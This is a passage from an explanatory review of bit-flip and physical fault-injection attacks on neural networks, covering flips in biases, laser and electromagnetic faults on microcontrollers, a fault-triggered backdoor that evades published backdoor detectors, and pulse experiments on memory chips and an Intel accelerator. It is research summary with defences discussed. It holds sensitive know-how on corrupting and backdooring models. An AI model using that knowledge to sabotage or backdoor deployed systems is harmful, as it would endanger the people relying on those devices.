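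The search also requires the attacker to know every weight and have suitable test data, and the flips must land on exactly the chosen bits. The attack therefore seemed impractical against a quantized model with secret weights, until researchers examined the parameters outside the int8 arrays.

### Flips in the biases

Abumandour reported an early form of the finding in his master's thesis. He flipped bits at random, only in the parameters that quantization leaves at higher precision, such as biases. Fourteen flips among more than 58 million bits reduced the accuracy of a quantized DenseNet121 network from 85% to 10%, the level of guessing among ten categories.

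Abumandour and colleagues later compared the two kinds of parameter in six quantized networks. They flipped one random bit in a tensor (an array of parameters), ran the network, and computed the squared change in the logits, the raw scores from which the network picks its answer. They averaged this over 200 trials. The average squared change was 65 to 12,000 times as large for the median bias tensor as for the median int8 tensor, depending on the network, which means that typical changes in the logits themselves differed by a factor of roughly 8 to 110. In the worked example above, the squared changes in the stored parameters differ by a factor of nearly 30 billion, so clipping presumably removes most of the difference before it reaches the output.

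A flipped bit in a high-precision tensor can ruin a network. In ResNet-18, a typical flip of this kind changed 54% of all intermediate values by more than a tenth and lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points. A typical flip in an int8 tensor changed 1% of the intermediate values and did not reduce accuracy.

Random flips seldom hit a bias, because more than nine-tenths of the bits are in int8 tensors. Abumandour and colleagues spread up to 64 flips over all the parameters, and the median accuracy of five of the six networks barely changed. The sixth, a small network that recognizes spoken commands, has 9.7% of its bits in 32-bit tensors, and its accuracy fell to chance in a third of the runs. The smallest networks, which are the most likely to run on a microcontroller, may therefore be less tolerant of random faults than experiments on large image classifiers suggest.

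When the researchers confined the random flips to the high-precision tensors, all six networks reached chance accuracy within 32 flips in at least 89.8% of runs. One of the six was a person detector with 85% accuracy before the attack, for which chance is 50%. These results assume ideal placement, meaning that every bit the simulation selects flips. Under the same assumption, the search by Rakin and colleagues needed between 6 and 19 flips on four of the networks. Random flips in the high-precision tensors needed a median of 2 to 4 in their successful runs, and the attacker did not have to know any of the weights. ResNet-50, the hardest of the six, took a median of 14.

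The attack also works on networks whose weights are stored in even fewer bits. Abumandour and colleagues cite a result that storing each weight in one bit raises the average number of flips the search needs on ResNet-20 from 28 to 541. But the biases stay at 32 bits, because binarizing them too would lower accuracy a lot. With weights of 4 or 6 bits, flips in the high-precision tensors still reduced two networks to chance accuracy in 94.6% to 98.7% of runs. Four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters each were only somewhat harder to break, losing all useful accuracy on a multiple-choice test within 64 flips in at least 81.5% of runs.

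Clipping the values further does not help much either. The researchers added Ranger, a published defence that cuts off each layer's outputs at the highest value seen during profiling, and the success rate did not change in any of the six networks. In 91% of the layers, Ranger's limits were identical to the int8 limits already in place. Stricter limits for each channel lowered the success rate on ResNet-50 from 89.8% to 66.5%, but it stayed at 96.8% or higher on the other five networks.

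Retraining offers partial protection because a model that keeps learning from new data can slowly correct a wrong bias. The researchers retrained each network for 50 rounds and flipped up to four bits per round. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 recovered some accuracy between flips, but their average accuracy still ended at 16% and 25%. The other four networks fell to chance accuracy in every run.

### Pruned networks

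Pruning a network leaves fewer bits to hit but also removes redundancy. *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance* (2024) compared three networks before and after pruning. The networks used different activation functions (the step that ends each layer), and the researchers could prune some more than others. The two most heavily pruned networks degraded more under bit flips than the third. The researchers suggest that in an oversized network, a random flip is more likely to hit a parameter that hardly affects the answer.

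The floating-point format is part of the reason pruned networks are more vulnerable to a flipped bit. A number between 1 and 2 has the exponent field 01111111. If the top bit of that field flips, the field becomes all ones, which the format reserves for infinity and "not a number", and the invalid result spreads through every later calculation. Pruning tends to remove channels whose parameters are close to 0, so a larger share of the remaining parameters lies between 1 and 2.

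In the pruning experiments in *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection*, flips in the top exponent bit had a mean error rate of about 20% in two networks with bounded activation functions. In these networks, 15% to 17% of the parameters were between 1 and 2, the range in which such a flip produces an invalid number. Invalid numbers could therefore account for roughly three-quarters of the errors in one network and four-fifths in the other. The network with ReLU had an error rate of 51%, although only 13% of its parameters were in that range, so most of its errors must have had another cause, presumably the enormous but valid numbers that ReLU lets through.

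Integer formats have no code for "not a number", so quantization removes this part of the danger. The loss of redundancy remains, but its size is uncertain because a comparison of three networks with different activation functions cannot separate the effect of pruning from that of the activation function.

### How test choices change the flip count

Research papers often summarize an attack by the number of flips it needs, and a defence by how far it raises that number. Hector and colleagues tested how much this number varies. They trained each of two networks five times from different random starting points, and attacked every trained copy with five different sets of images. The standard test flips bits without limit until accuracy falls to the level of random guessing, about 11% for ten categories. The table gives the lowest and highest averages among the five copies of each network.

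| Accuracy the attacker wants to reach | Flips needed, ResNet-20 | Flips needed, VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.6 to 3.6 | 3.0 to 4.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 to 6.6 | 6.6 to 9.0 |
| 25% | 3.6 to 12.4 | 13.2 to 19.6 |
| 11% (guessing) | 7.0 to 27.4 | 42.6 to 113.2 |

Most of the flips, and most of the variation in their number, occur as accuracy falls from 25% to 11%. A network that is right a quarter of the time is already useless, so a real attacker would have little reason to continue. With the standard goal, the same VGG-11 design can look nearly three times as robust just because its training started from different random numbers. A defence that doubled the number of flips needed would be within that spread. Hector and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers either fix the attacker's budget of flips in advance or report several goals, as the table does. A budget also suits physical attacks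 better, since each fault takes effort and may set off a detector.

One striking discrepancy in the number of flips needed was traced to a single model. An earlier paper reported two averages for VGG-11, about 57 flips in one experiment and about 16 in another, and the same researchers later published a model that needs only 10. In that model, almost every weight is close to 0, but each layer has one weight with a size of about 3. This largest weight sets the scale for the whole layer, and flipping a sign bit moves any weight by half the range. Every tiny weight can therefore jump by about 3, far more than in a normally trained network.

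Changing the learning rate (the size of each training step) also altered the flip count by about 45 for a simple network without the usual image-processing layers. A simple variation of the search did much better than the standard version on this kind of network, so the standard attack made the network look safer than it was. A high flip count may therefore mean only that the search was a poor match for the network. Hector and colleagues also cite a finding that, on heavily pruned networks, ranking bits by the weight multiplied by its gradient works better than using the gradient alone.

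The success threshold can also affect how attacks compare. Abumandour and colleagues count a run as successful only if accuracy falls to chance. By that measure, their attack beat three searches in all 24 combinations of network and simulated memory. When they counted any relative accuracy loss of more than 10% as a success, one of the searches did better in four of the 24. On two networks, the original search stopped because accuracy on its own small batch of images had fallen to chance, but accuracy on the 1,000 examples used for scoring was still slightly above chance, at 13.0% and 50.3%. Both runs count as failures under the strict threshold, although neither network was still usable.

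### What simulation leaves out

A simulation can flip any bit, but real memory has weak cells in fixed places, and many of them change in only one direction. In the laser experiment on flash described earlier, the laser turned chosen 0s into 1s. A method that works only in that direction cannot change the sign bit of a negative int8 weight, because that bit is already 1. *DeepHammer* (2020) accounts for these limits when searching for bits to flip. Its program checks each candidate and skips it if the attacker's particular memory chips cannot flip a bit in that position and direction.

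Abumandour and colleagues calculated how severe the restriction is. They assumed that only one bit in 100 million is weak enough to flip and that the attacker can choose from a gibibyte of memory. The chance of finding a place where one specified bit would flip is then 0.26%. For 28 specified bits, the average that a search needs on ResNet-20, it is about 2 in 10^113. An attacker who accepts a flip anywhere in the high-precision tensors has at least a 94.8% chance of landing one. In simulations with that memory, the three searches never reduced any network's accuracy to chance level, while the attack on high-precision tensors did so in up to 84% of runs. The assumption is harsh for the attacker, since the most resistant of 40 memory modules in an earlier study had 11 times as many weak cells and the median module had 3,300 times as many. Abumandour's team also carried out its attack on a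 real computer.

Accidental faults raise a similar difficulty, because their pattern matters as much as their number. Simulations of single flips leave out two of these patterns. The first is a common model, used in *SANAI*, in which every bit flips independently with the same probability. The second is permanent faults, which occur in some real hardware. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) lists cells stuck at 0 or 1 among the usual failures of memristive hardware, an experimental kind of memory that stores values as electrical resistance. A stuck cell does no harm while it matches the correct bit, but it corrupts the new value each time an update writes the opposite bit.

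A fault can also change the program that runs the model. In *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied models compiled into executable code and attacked bits in that code rather than in the weights. The attacker doesn't need to know the weights, and a simulation that changes only weights cannot reveal the attack. A fault that makes the processor skip an instruction changes neither the weights nor the stored code. Its effect depends on which step the processor was carrying out and how the compiler arranged the loop, so researchers have to test it on the chip that runs the model.

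## Laboratory faults in microcontrollers

The first proposal to attack a neural network with faults appeared in 2017 and relied on simulation. A laboratory demonstration on a microcontroller followed in 2018, which *DeepBaR* (2024) describes as the first practical attack of this kind. Causing a fault in a real chip is harder than changing a number in a file, because the experimenter has to find a spot on the chip and a moment in the program where a disturbance has a useful effect. Many attempts do nothing or crash the device.

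### Four ways to disturb a chip

A voltage or clock glitch affects the whole chip at once, so an attacker can choose when to cause a fault but not where. Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, used both methods on a microcontroller. They consider clock glitches more consistent but harder to use, because the attacker needs access to the chip's clock signal. Both methods are cheap and don't require opening the chip's package.

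Electromagnetic fault injection acts on a smaller area. In *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) tested a chip 4 mm square and found that the pulse had a useful effect only within a region of 0.2 by 0.1 mm. The pulse changes voltages inside the circuit, so signals arrive late and the processor may carry out a wrong instruction or skip one. A laser is more precise. Its light produces a current in the transistors it hits, which can change a single bit. The package blocks light, so the attacker first has to cut it open without destroying the chip.

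Gaine and colleagues estimate that a laser bench costs about €100,000 and an electromagnetic one about €30,000. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) nevertheless call electromagnetic injection inexpensive, presumably compared with a laser.

| Technique | Precision | Cost | Does the chip have to be opened? | Typical fault |
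|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage glitch | Whole chip, at a chosen moment | Low | No, but the attacker needs access to the power supply | Skipped instructions, corrupted data |
| Clock glitch | Whole chip, at a chosen moment | Low | No, but the attacker needs access to the clock signal | Skipped or wrong instructions |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Small region of the chip | About €30,000 | No | Skipped instructions, changed data |
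| Laser | Down to a single bit | About €100,000 | Yes | Changed bits, skipped instructions |

All four techniques can make a processor skip an instruction. *Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks* (2014) states that replacing an instruction with one of the attacker's choice is much harder, and reports no known practical attack that does so. *SNIFF* (2020) also classes instruction skips as a practical fault, and describes flipping one chosen bit as the most advanced. *Experimental Analysis of the Electromagnetic Instruction Skip Fault Model* reports that an electromagnetic pulse can skip several instructions in a row, although researchers usually assume that a fault skips exactly one.

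### Laser faults in activation functions and weights

*DeepLaser* (Breier, Hou and colleagues, 2018) describes the first laboratory attack. The researchers aimed a laser at the ATmega328P, an 8-bit microcontroller on the Arduino Uno, a popular hobbyist board. The chip ran a small random network with 19 inputs, 12 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. The researchers injected one fault at a time into the hidden layer's activation function.

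For a positive input, the ReLU code stores the value and then jumps past the lines that would store 0. When the laser made the processor skip that jump, it ran those lines, so the neuron's output was 0 whatever its input. The activation functions sigmoid and tanh contain a minus sign inside an exponential. Skipping the step that applies the minus sign changed a sigmoid output of y to 1 − y and a tanh output of y to −y. When the researchers attacked softmax, the function that turns the final scores into probabilities, the chip returned either nothing or invalid values.

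Each of these faults alters only one neuron. To estimate their effect on a useful network, Breier and colleagues simulated them in networks that recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test collection. They placed the faults in the last hidden layer, which had between 15 and 80 neurons. To change the answer more than half the time, an attacker would have to hit at least half of that layer's neurons if the layer used sigmoid or tanh, and at least three-quarters if it used ReLU. In a layer of 80 neurons, that means 40 to 60 well-timed laser shots per picture.

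Later experiments targeted the weights. The laser test on flash described earlier (Dumont and colleagues, 2021) used only plain data and could only turn 0s into 1s. In *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023) applied the method to working networks on a chip with an ARM Cortex-M3, a common 32-bit processor. The larger of their two main test networks had 620 int8 parameters and correctly recognized 92% of handwritten digits.

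This chip reads four weights at a time, so a laser in a fixed position reaches the same bit in every fourth weight. The researchers adapted the progressive bit search to ignore any bit that the laser cannot reach or that is already 1, and to rank the rest by how much damage setting them would do. They ran the search in simulation and then fired the laser only as the chip read the selected weights. Setting five bits, 0.1% of the total, reduced accuracy from 92% to 39%. Setting ten reduced it to 25%, and further faults made no difference. Accuracy had fallen by nearly the same amounts in the simulation.

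The flash contained the correct weights throughout. A device that rereads its weights from flash for every image would therefore have to check the values as it uses them, because a separate read before or after would find no errors.

Faults can also reveal weights. If an attacker forces a bit to 1 and the network's outputs never change, the bit was probably already 1. In simulation, Dumont and colleagues used this method to recover 91.9% of the top bits of a 109,000-parameter network. Hommes and colleagues report that Hector and colleagues (2023) used a laser to extract weights from the same type of chip.

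### One skipped instruction

The attack on activation functions needed dozens of faults because each one affected a single neuron. Gaine and colleagues looked for steps where skipping one instruction would affect much more of the calculation. They used a network with 70,914 parameters that sorts small pictures of clothing into ten categories. The chip had a Cortex-M4, a somewhat more powerful processor than the M3. The network was 91% accurate on a computer, but on the chip it classified 77 of the 100 test pictures correctly, partly because the software library's integer arithmetic sometimes overflowed.

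The network's first layer applies 32 filters to the image in a loop. At the end of each pass, an instruction jumps back to start the next filter. If the processor skips that jump, the remaining filters never run. Gaine and colleagues used electromagnetic pulses to induce this fault, and the results closely matched their simulation except where a pulse crashed the board. Stopping the loop about halfway made little difference to accuracy, which the researchers attribute to redundancy in the network, but stopping at the first filter reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.

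At that point the network repeated its answer to the previous picture rather than answering at random, because the results of the earlier calculation were still in working memory and the later layers processed them again. Gaine and colleagues point out that a device that checks identity could accept a stranger immediately after an authorized person. The next normal run overwrites the old data, so the attack leaves no trace. Clearing the memory between pictures would prevent the repetition, though the first layer would still fail.

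The second experiment targeted the step that loads a bias in a later layer. In simulation, the fault replaced the bias with a memory address, which is a far larger number. The laser produced a similar value, while the electromagnetic pulse produced other wrong values. The researchers corrupted one of the layer's 24 biases at a time. For the first four, accuracy fell from 77% to between 26% and 41% with the laser, and to between 35% and 56% with the pulse. They report similar results for the others. A fault in the first bias made the network classify about half of the pictures as "T-shirt". The library stores biases in 8 bits, so this damage did not depend on the 32-bit biases that make stored parameters vulnerable. In simulation, limiting the neuron's value to a fixed range restored the original accuracy.

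In the third experiment, Gaine and colleagues made the processor skip the step in ReLU that replaces a negative value with 0. With the laser, accuracy was 74%, as the simulation had predicted, and the network classified only three fewer pictures correctly than it did without the fault. With the electromagnetic pulse, accuracy was 61%, because the pulse sometimes also forced positive values to 0, which had not happened in the simulation or with the laser. A simulation of skipped instructions therefore predicts the effects of a laser better than those of an electromagnetic pulse.

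How the program is written also affects the outcome. Gaine and colleagues simulated the same network with CMSIS-NN, ARM's optimized library for such processors, which arranges the first layer's calculation differently. Skipping a single instruction in that layer made the network classify 98 of 100 pictures as "T-shirt". They did not reproduce this result on the chip.

### A forced answer from the final step

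An attacker can also leave every layer alone and disrupt the step that turns the final scores into an answer. Many classifiers end with softmax, which converts the scores x into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(x_i) / Σ exp(x_j)

The program loops through the classes. For each class, it calculates the exponential of the score, stores the result and adds it to a running total. It then divides each stored value by the total. Suppose three classes have scores of 1, 3 and 2. Their exponentials are 2.7, 20.1 and 7.4, which add up to 30.2, so the probabilities are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, and the second class has the highest.

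If the processor skips the instruction that jumps back for the second class, the loop ends with 2.7 stored for the first class, still 0 for the other two, and a total of 2.7. The probabilities become 1, 0 and 0, so the program picks the first class whatever the scores were.

Fukuda, Yoshida and Fujino (2022), in *Fault Injection Attacks Utilizing Waveform Pattern Matching against Neural Networks*, caused this fault with a clock glitch on an 8-bit microcontroller, the ATxmega128. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clock Glitch Fault Attacks on Deep Neural Networks and Their Countermeasures*, extended the attack to a 32-bit chip with a Cortex-M4. According to Hommes and colleagues, the fault made the network assign every input to the first class in both cases. The attacker cannot choose another class, so the attack is useful only if the first class happens to suit the attacker.

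Checking the weights alone would not detect this attack, because every weight stays correct and the network calculates the right scores. Hommes and colleagues mention a simple test of whether the probabilities add up to 1, but the forced answer in the example above would pass it. Fukuda and colleagues proposed counting the passes through the loop, which would reveal that some are missing.

A temporary fault can have a permanent effect if the device learns while in use. Slooff and colleagues attacked programs that learn by trial and error to cross a grid without falling into holes. One of these programs used a small neural network. Faults during learning corrupted its stored weights, and the errors remained after the glitch ended, whereas faults while the trained network was choosing a move changed the move but not the weights.

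The researchers also tested a simulated traffic-light controller that used a learned table of values rather than a neural network to make decisions. A single infinite value in the table increased the vehicles' total waiting time 148-fold, with less than 4% of the table corrupted. However, the researchers found no voltage glitch that could reliably force one of the controller's two possible actions.

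### A backdoor that a physical fault triggers

Hommes and colleagues' LATCH attack combines a physical fault with a backdoor. Someone with access to the model before the device ships alters it so that a very high number at one point in the calculation forces a chosen answer. The number stays low in normal use, but someone near the device can later raise it with an electromagnetic pulse or a voltage glitch while the network is running. In *FooBaR* (2021), the faults instead occur during training and plant the backdoor.

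The researchers planted backdoors in two ways. For most of their networks, they tampered with a tenth of the training examples so that the network learned to associate the high number with class 7. For one digit recognizer, they edited the finished int8 weights instead, using no training data. They tested the networks on Cortex-M4 microcontrollers, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories.

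The table shows how often a disturbance caused exactly the intended change. When it did, the network gave the attacker's answer in every test.

| Network | Where the fault occurs | Accuracy without faults | Successful electromagnetic pulses | Successful voltage glitches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | One pixel of the input | 99.3% | 34.3% | 32.2% |
| Digits | Output of the first layer | 99.4% | 20.2% | 99.9% |
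| Digits | Output of the second layer | 99.4% (trained) or 97.4% (edited) | 17.8% | 100% |
| Digits | One multiply-and-add instruction in the second layer | 97.4% (edited) | 13.0% | Not tested |
| Photographs | Output of the second layer | 84.4% | 5.8% | 100% |

(One results table labels the backdoor in the photograph network as edited, but the text states that the researchers planted all the backdoors for photographs during training.)

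Most electromagnetic pulses failed, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. When the researchers targeted the multiply-and-add instruction, the first success came after a median of six attempts. At a success rate of 5.8%, an attacker would need about 17 attempts on average. The high success rates for voltage glitches were measured on a different board, which its maker sells for this kind of experiment, so the two columns do not show that glitches are generally more reliable than pulses.

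A buyer who tested one of these networks would probably not notice the backdoor. The edited digit recognizer was two percentage points less accurate than the trained ones, a smaller loss than the MLPerf Tiny benchmark allows for quantization. In the researchers' tests, the same fault had no effect on a network without the backdoor.

Hommes and colleagues then ran four published backdoor detectors. One, Neural Cleanse, searches for a small change that would push every picture into the same class. Another, STRIP, overlays other pictures on the input and raises an alarm if the answer hardly varies. In the digit recognizers, all four detectors found the backdoor triggered by a pixel, three found the backdoor in the first layer, and one found the backdoor in the second layer. In the photograph networks, the same three backdoors were found by three, one and none of the detectors, respectively.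 The researchers attribute this decline to the detectors' reliance on changes to the input, which the physical fault never alters. When they had STRIP inject the fault during its own test, it detected the backdoor almost every time but also rejected nearly all legitimate inputs.

The researchers had more success with a defence against the fault itself. They rewrote the routine that copies the input to calculate each value twice, adding and then removing a different random number each time, and compare the results. The check detected a fault in 21.4% of 500 attempts, and no fault got past it. Two faults in quick succession could still defeat the comparison. The researchers' equipment could not deliver the second pulse soon enough, but they name a commercial tool that could. Protecting the multiply-and-add instruction in the same way turns one instruction into ten, which would make the network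 roughly ten times slower. They examined that version only in simulation.

A hash or signature would detect the planted backdoor only if the attacker altered the model after the developer had hashed or signed it.

The attack requires equipment near the device. Someone who can plant a backdoor could avoid this by using a pattern in the picture, such as a sticker, as the trigger. A fault trigger is harder for testers to find, though, and a passer-by cannot set it off by accident. However, the attacker needs access to the model early on and to the device later. The backdoor must also match the exact change that a fault causes in one particular chip and program, so a software update could make it useless.

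### Laboratory conditions and real devices

The experimenters had advantages that an attacker would have to replace. The most important was a reference from the chip or its program for when to inject the fault. Breier and colleagues, Gaine and colleagues, Slooff and colleagues, Hommes and colleagues, and both of Dumont's teams working with networks and test words all had one.

A product on sale sends no such signal. Slooff and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect a real attacker to practise on an identical device and then take the timing from another visible event, such as a message to the target device.

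Fukuda and colleagues, and later An and colleagues in *Practical Fault Attacks on DNN Model Using Slope-based SAD Pattern Matching*, attacked softmax without a supplied signal. They timed their attacks by comparing the chip's own electrical signal with a recorded one. Gaine and colleagues expect this to work for other steps too, because the many loops in a network produce a recognizable pattern of emissions. Timing these attacks therefore takes skill and preparation, but the difficulty does not rule them out.

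Dumont, Gaine, Hommes and their colleagues also knew the program they were attacking. They all used NNoM, an open-source library, so they could look up which instruction to disturb. Someone attacking a commercial product would usually have to extract and analyze the compiled program first. Even knowing the code, Gaine and colleagues found later passes of the filter loop so hard to hit with the laser that they tested only the first.

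The networks were small. The digit recognizer attacked through its weights had 620 parameters, while the person detector described earlier takes up 250 kilobytes. Dumont and colleagues argue that working out how a given chip arranges its flash is a bigger obstacle than the size of the network, since simulation can find the sensitive bits in large models too. Size should matter even less for attacks that skip instructions, because softmax uses the same loop whether the layers before it contain a thousand weights or a million.

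The need for physical access is a firmer limit, at least for microcontrollers. In *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks Really*, Breier and Hou (2022) conclude that attackers can inject faults into most common processors from ARM, Intel and AMD. But someone usually has to be next to the device with the equipment. On some larger ARM processors, attackers can inject faults remotely using software. *DeepBaR* cites two such attacks, CLKSCREW and VoltJockey, which misuse the processor's power-saving controls to make it skip instructions.

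Fault injection is worth the effort only when the manufacturer has locked the programming port and the device verifies a signature on its model, because otherwise the attacker can rewrite the model. The experiments therefore matter most for well-protected products, such as locks and payment terminals, where an attacker may gain enough from one device to justify weeks of preparation.

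## Laboratory faults in memory chips and accelerators

Most faults in the microcontroller experiments changed one value or skipped one instruction. A magnetic pulse over a separate memory chip can change millions of stored bits at once. Researchers have also aimed pulses at accelerators, whose internal layout the manufacturer keeps secret. Both kinds of experiment used large image classifiers, including some of the networks from the bit-flip simulations.

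### One pulse, four number formats

For *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier and colleagues stored the weights of four image classifiers on a memory chip and disturbed the chip with a magnetic pulse. To test how much the number format matters, they prepared each network in 32-bit and 16-bit floating point, in int8, and in int4, which can represent only the whole numbers from −8 to 7. The chip had 4 megabytes of static RAM, which microcontrollers use as working memory, and no ECC.

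Every model was larger than the chip, so the researchers cut each one into 4-megabyte pieces. For each of 352 pieces, they wrote the piece to the chip, fired a single pulse, read the contents back, and put the corrupted piece into an otherwise intact model. A desktop graphics card ran that model on 4,096 pictures. The pictures fall into 1,000 categories, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.1%. The intact models scored between 67% and 76%.

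On average, the pulse changed 6.0% of the bits in a piece of a 32-bit floating-point model, 6.1% for 16-bit floating point, 6.2% for int4 and 7.5% for int8. That is 2 to 2.5 million bits per pulse, whereas the search described earlier ruined ResNet-18 with 13 chosen flips. The int8 models received slightly more faults than the others, so they cannot have done better because of fewer faults.

The table shows accuracy after a pulse on the first piece of a model, the middle pieces and the last piece.

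| Network and format | Intact | First piece | Middle pieces | Last piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, int8 | 68.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| ResNet-34, int8 | 72.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50, int8 | 75.2% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50, int4 | 74.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 22.2% |
| VGG-11, 32-bit float | 68.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| VGG-11, 16-bit float | 68.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 62.8% |
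| VGG-11, int8 | 68.2% | 0.2% | 68.1% | 54.1% |
| VGG-11, int4 | 68.2% | 0.1% | 65.0% | 20.2% |

The researchers left out the other combinations (the three ResNets in both floating-point formats, and ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 in int4) because accuracy was too low wherever the pulse hit. The abstract's figure of about 70% accuracy for int8 VGG-11 after a pulse holds only for the middle pieces, where the pulse did almost no damage. A pulse on the first piece reduced every network's accuracy to chance level in every format.

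Floating-point models failed because corrupted exponent bits can make weights enormous or invalid, whereas integer weights always stay within a fixed range. In 32-bit models, 1.27% of the weights in a piece, or about 13,000, became "not a number". In one piece of ResNet-18, the weights ranged from −1.04 to 0.76 before the pulse and reached about ±3.4 × 10^38 afterwards. Only 0.1% of 16-bit weights became invalid, but their range grew about a million-fold, which was nearly always enough to ruin the model.

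Some of the advantage of int8 may be specific to this chip. The pulse overwrote whole rows of memory with a repeated byte, often 11111110, rather than flipping bits at random. The overwritten rows formed regular stripes, mostly in the first half of the chip. The same addresses went wrong in tests on several days, which Breier and colleagues attribute to the circuits that transfer the data. Four 11111110 bytes in a row make a 32-bit floating-point number of about −1.7 × 10^38, but as an int8 weight in two's complement, each byte is −2, which is close to 0 and so fairly harmless. (The paper states that a byte of all ones sets an int8 weight to its maximum, but in two's complement it means −1.) A fault that wrote 10000000 in the same places would have set each weight to −128 and might have done far more damage.

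The differences between networks have a simpler cause, which is their size. VGG-11 has one layer with 103 million weights, which takes up 98 megabytes in int8. A piece covers about 4% of that layer, and the pulse corrupts about 15% of the bytes in a piece, so only 0.6% of the layer's weights change. Int8 ResNet-18 fits in three pieces, so a pulse on one of them hits about a third of the network. The person detector described earlier takes up 250 kilobytes, several times less than the capacity of the most heavily corrupted part of the chip. A single pulse could damage all of its layers, so the result for the middle of VGG-11 gives little reassurance about models on microcontrollers.

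Breier and colleagues assume an attacker who can reach the memory chip before or while the device starts. Even a plain checksum would detect corruption on this scale if the device computed it after the pulse, from the copy in that chip.

Goswami and colleagues (2025) ran a related experiment on hardware for small devices, which Breier and colleagues summarize. The int8 models classified small colour photographs and were stored in ferroelectric memory, which keeps its contents without power. Pulses while the weights were loading corrupted the stored copy, and lightweight models lost up to 40% of their accuracy. Larger models lost less, consistent with the results for VGG-11. Restarting a device would not repair weights in such memory, but a load-time check would find the damage at the next start.

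### Whether the pulses reached the biases

Int8 VGG-11 withstood about 2.5 million changed bits in its middle pieces, while Abumandour and colleagues ruined quantized networks with a few random flips in the biases and other high-precision parameters. Both results can hold, because the pulses that changed VGG-11's bits may never have hit a bias.

Breier and colleagues describe the pieces as segments of the networks' weight arrays and give number formats only for weights. They do not mention biases, so it is unclear whether the biases were on the memory chip or stayed in the intact part of the model. The number of pieces is consistent with both possibilities, because an int8 copy of VGG-11 fills 32 pieces with or without the 11,944 biases among its about 132.9 million parameters.

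Even if the biases were stored beside the weights, most pulses on the middle of VGG-11 would have missed them. The largest layer has 4,096 biases, which take up 16 kilobytes as 32-bit integers and would fit in one or two of the roughly 25 pieces that the layer occupies. Only a pulse on a piece containing biases could corrupt them, possibly hundreds at once, so the outcome would depend on how the file was laid out.

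Scattered faults, such as those from cosmic rays, follow a different arithmetic. If the biases hold a share p of all the bits in a model, the chance that k random flips hit at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The 32-bit biases make up about 0.036% of int8 VGG-11, so it takes around 1,900 random bit flips to have an even chance of hitting one. The share is larger in most models that run on small devices. Abumandour found that keeping two extra copies of the high-precision parameters enlarged his models by 3.7% on average, which means these parameters made up about 1.9% of a model. At that share, 37 flips give an even chance of hitting one. In the spoken-command network, the share is 9.7% and seven flips are enough. Not every hit is harmful, since flips in the low-order half of a 32-bit bias have much less effect.

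The pulse experiment therefore supports the claim that int8 weights tolerate faults better than floating-point weights, but not the broader claim that a quantized model as a whole tolerates them better.

### The Intel Neural Compute Stick 2

The memory experiment ran the corrupted models on a separate computer. In two other studies, researchers aimed pulses at an accelerator while a model was loaded on it. Both studies used Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, which plugs into a USB port. The host computer compiles each model with Intel's OpenVINO software before sending it to the stick. Intel publishes neither the chip's layout nor a way to read its memory.

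Bhasin, Jap and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Electromagnetic Fault Injection on Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, attacked a stick running a small neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. They removed the plastic case but did not open the chip. Because they could not tell when the stick reached a given layer, they fired bursts of electromagnetic pulses throughout the calculation. Most of the faults from 10 million injections were crashes or failures to load the model. The researchers then chose settings that had caused a wrong answer and repeated them 100 times. The stick gave a wrong answer in 21% of these repetitions, reported a system error in 32% and was unaffected in 47%.

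There were two kinds of wrong answer. In one, a few values in a late layer jumped from around −2 to more than 2,000, and the network assigned a probability of exactly 1 to a wrong digit. In the other, many values in an earlier layer shifted by about 1 on average, which left the probabilities spread over several digits. Some pulses changed about 300 values in the first layer, but so slightly that the answer stayed the same. The researchers could not choose which wrong digit appeared.

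In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) tested the same device with ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-11. They first ran about 16,000 trials to find positions and settings that had an effect. A program steered this search towards faults, so its results cannot be used as fault rates. They then chose one sensitive spot and ran 1,536 trials there, each with a single pulse and 512 images. In half of these trials, the pulse came while the stick was classifying images. In the other half, it came before the first image, while the stick was idle with a model loaded.

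The outcomes fall into four classes. "No change" means that accuracy stayed within one percentage point of normal, and "minor" covers larger differences of up to 50 points. In a "collapse", accuracy fell by more than 50 points and stayed low until the host reloaded the model. In a "hang", the stick stopped responding or reported an error, and had to be powered off and on. Each row of the table totals 256 trials.

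| Network | State of the stick | No change | Minor | Collapse | Hang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Working | 146 | 1 | 61 | 48 |
| ResNet-50 | Working | 122 | 7 | 79 | 48 |
| VGG-11 | Working | 64 | 41 | 48 | 103 |
| ResNet-18 | Idle | 175 | 0 | 47 | 34 |
| ResNet-50 | Idle | 138 | 0 | 68 | 50 |
| VGG-11 | Idle | 91 | 60 | 75 | 30 |

Depending on the network and the timing, 18% to 31% of pulses made accuracy collapse, from between 71% and 78% to between 1% and 5%. The host program received no sign of this because the stick kept returning scores as normal. A hang is less dangerous in this respect, since any program waiting for an answer will detect that none arrives.

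VGG-11 suffered more minor losses than the ResNets. Kučerák and colleagues suggest that its very large final layers absorb some of the damage, but they could not test this. They also have not confirmed why VGG-11 hung in 40% of trials when the stick was working but in only 12% when it was idle.

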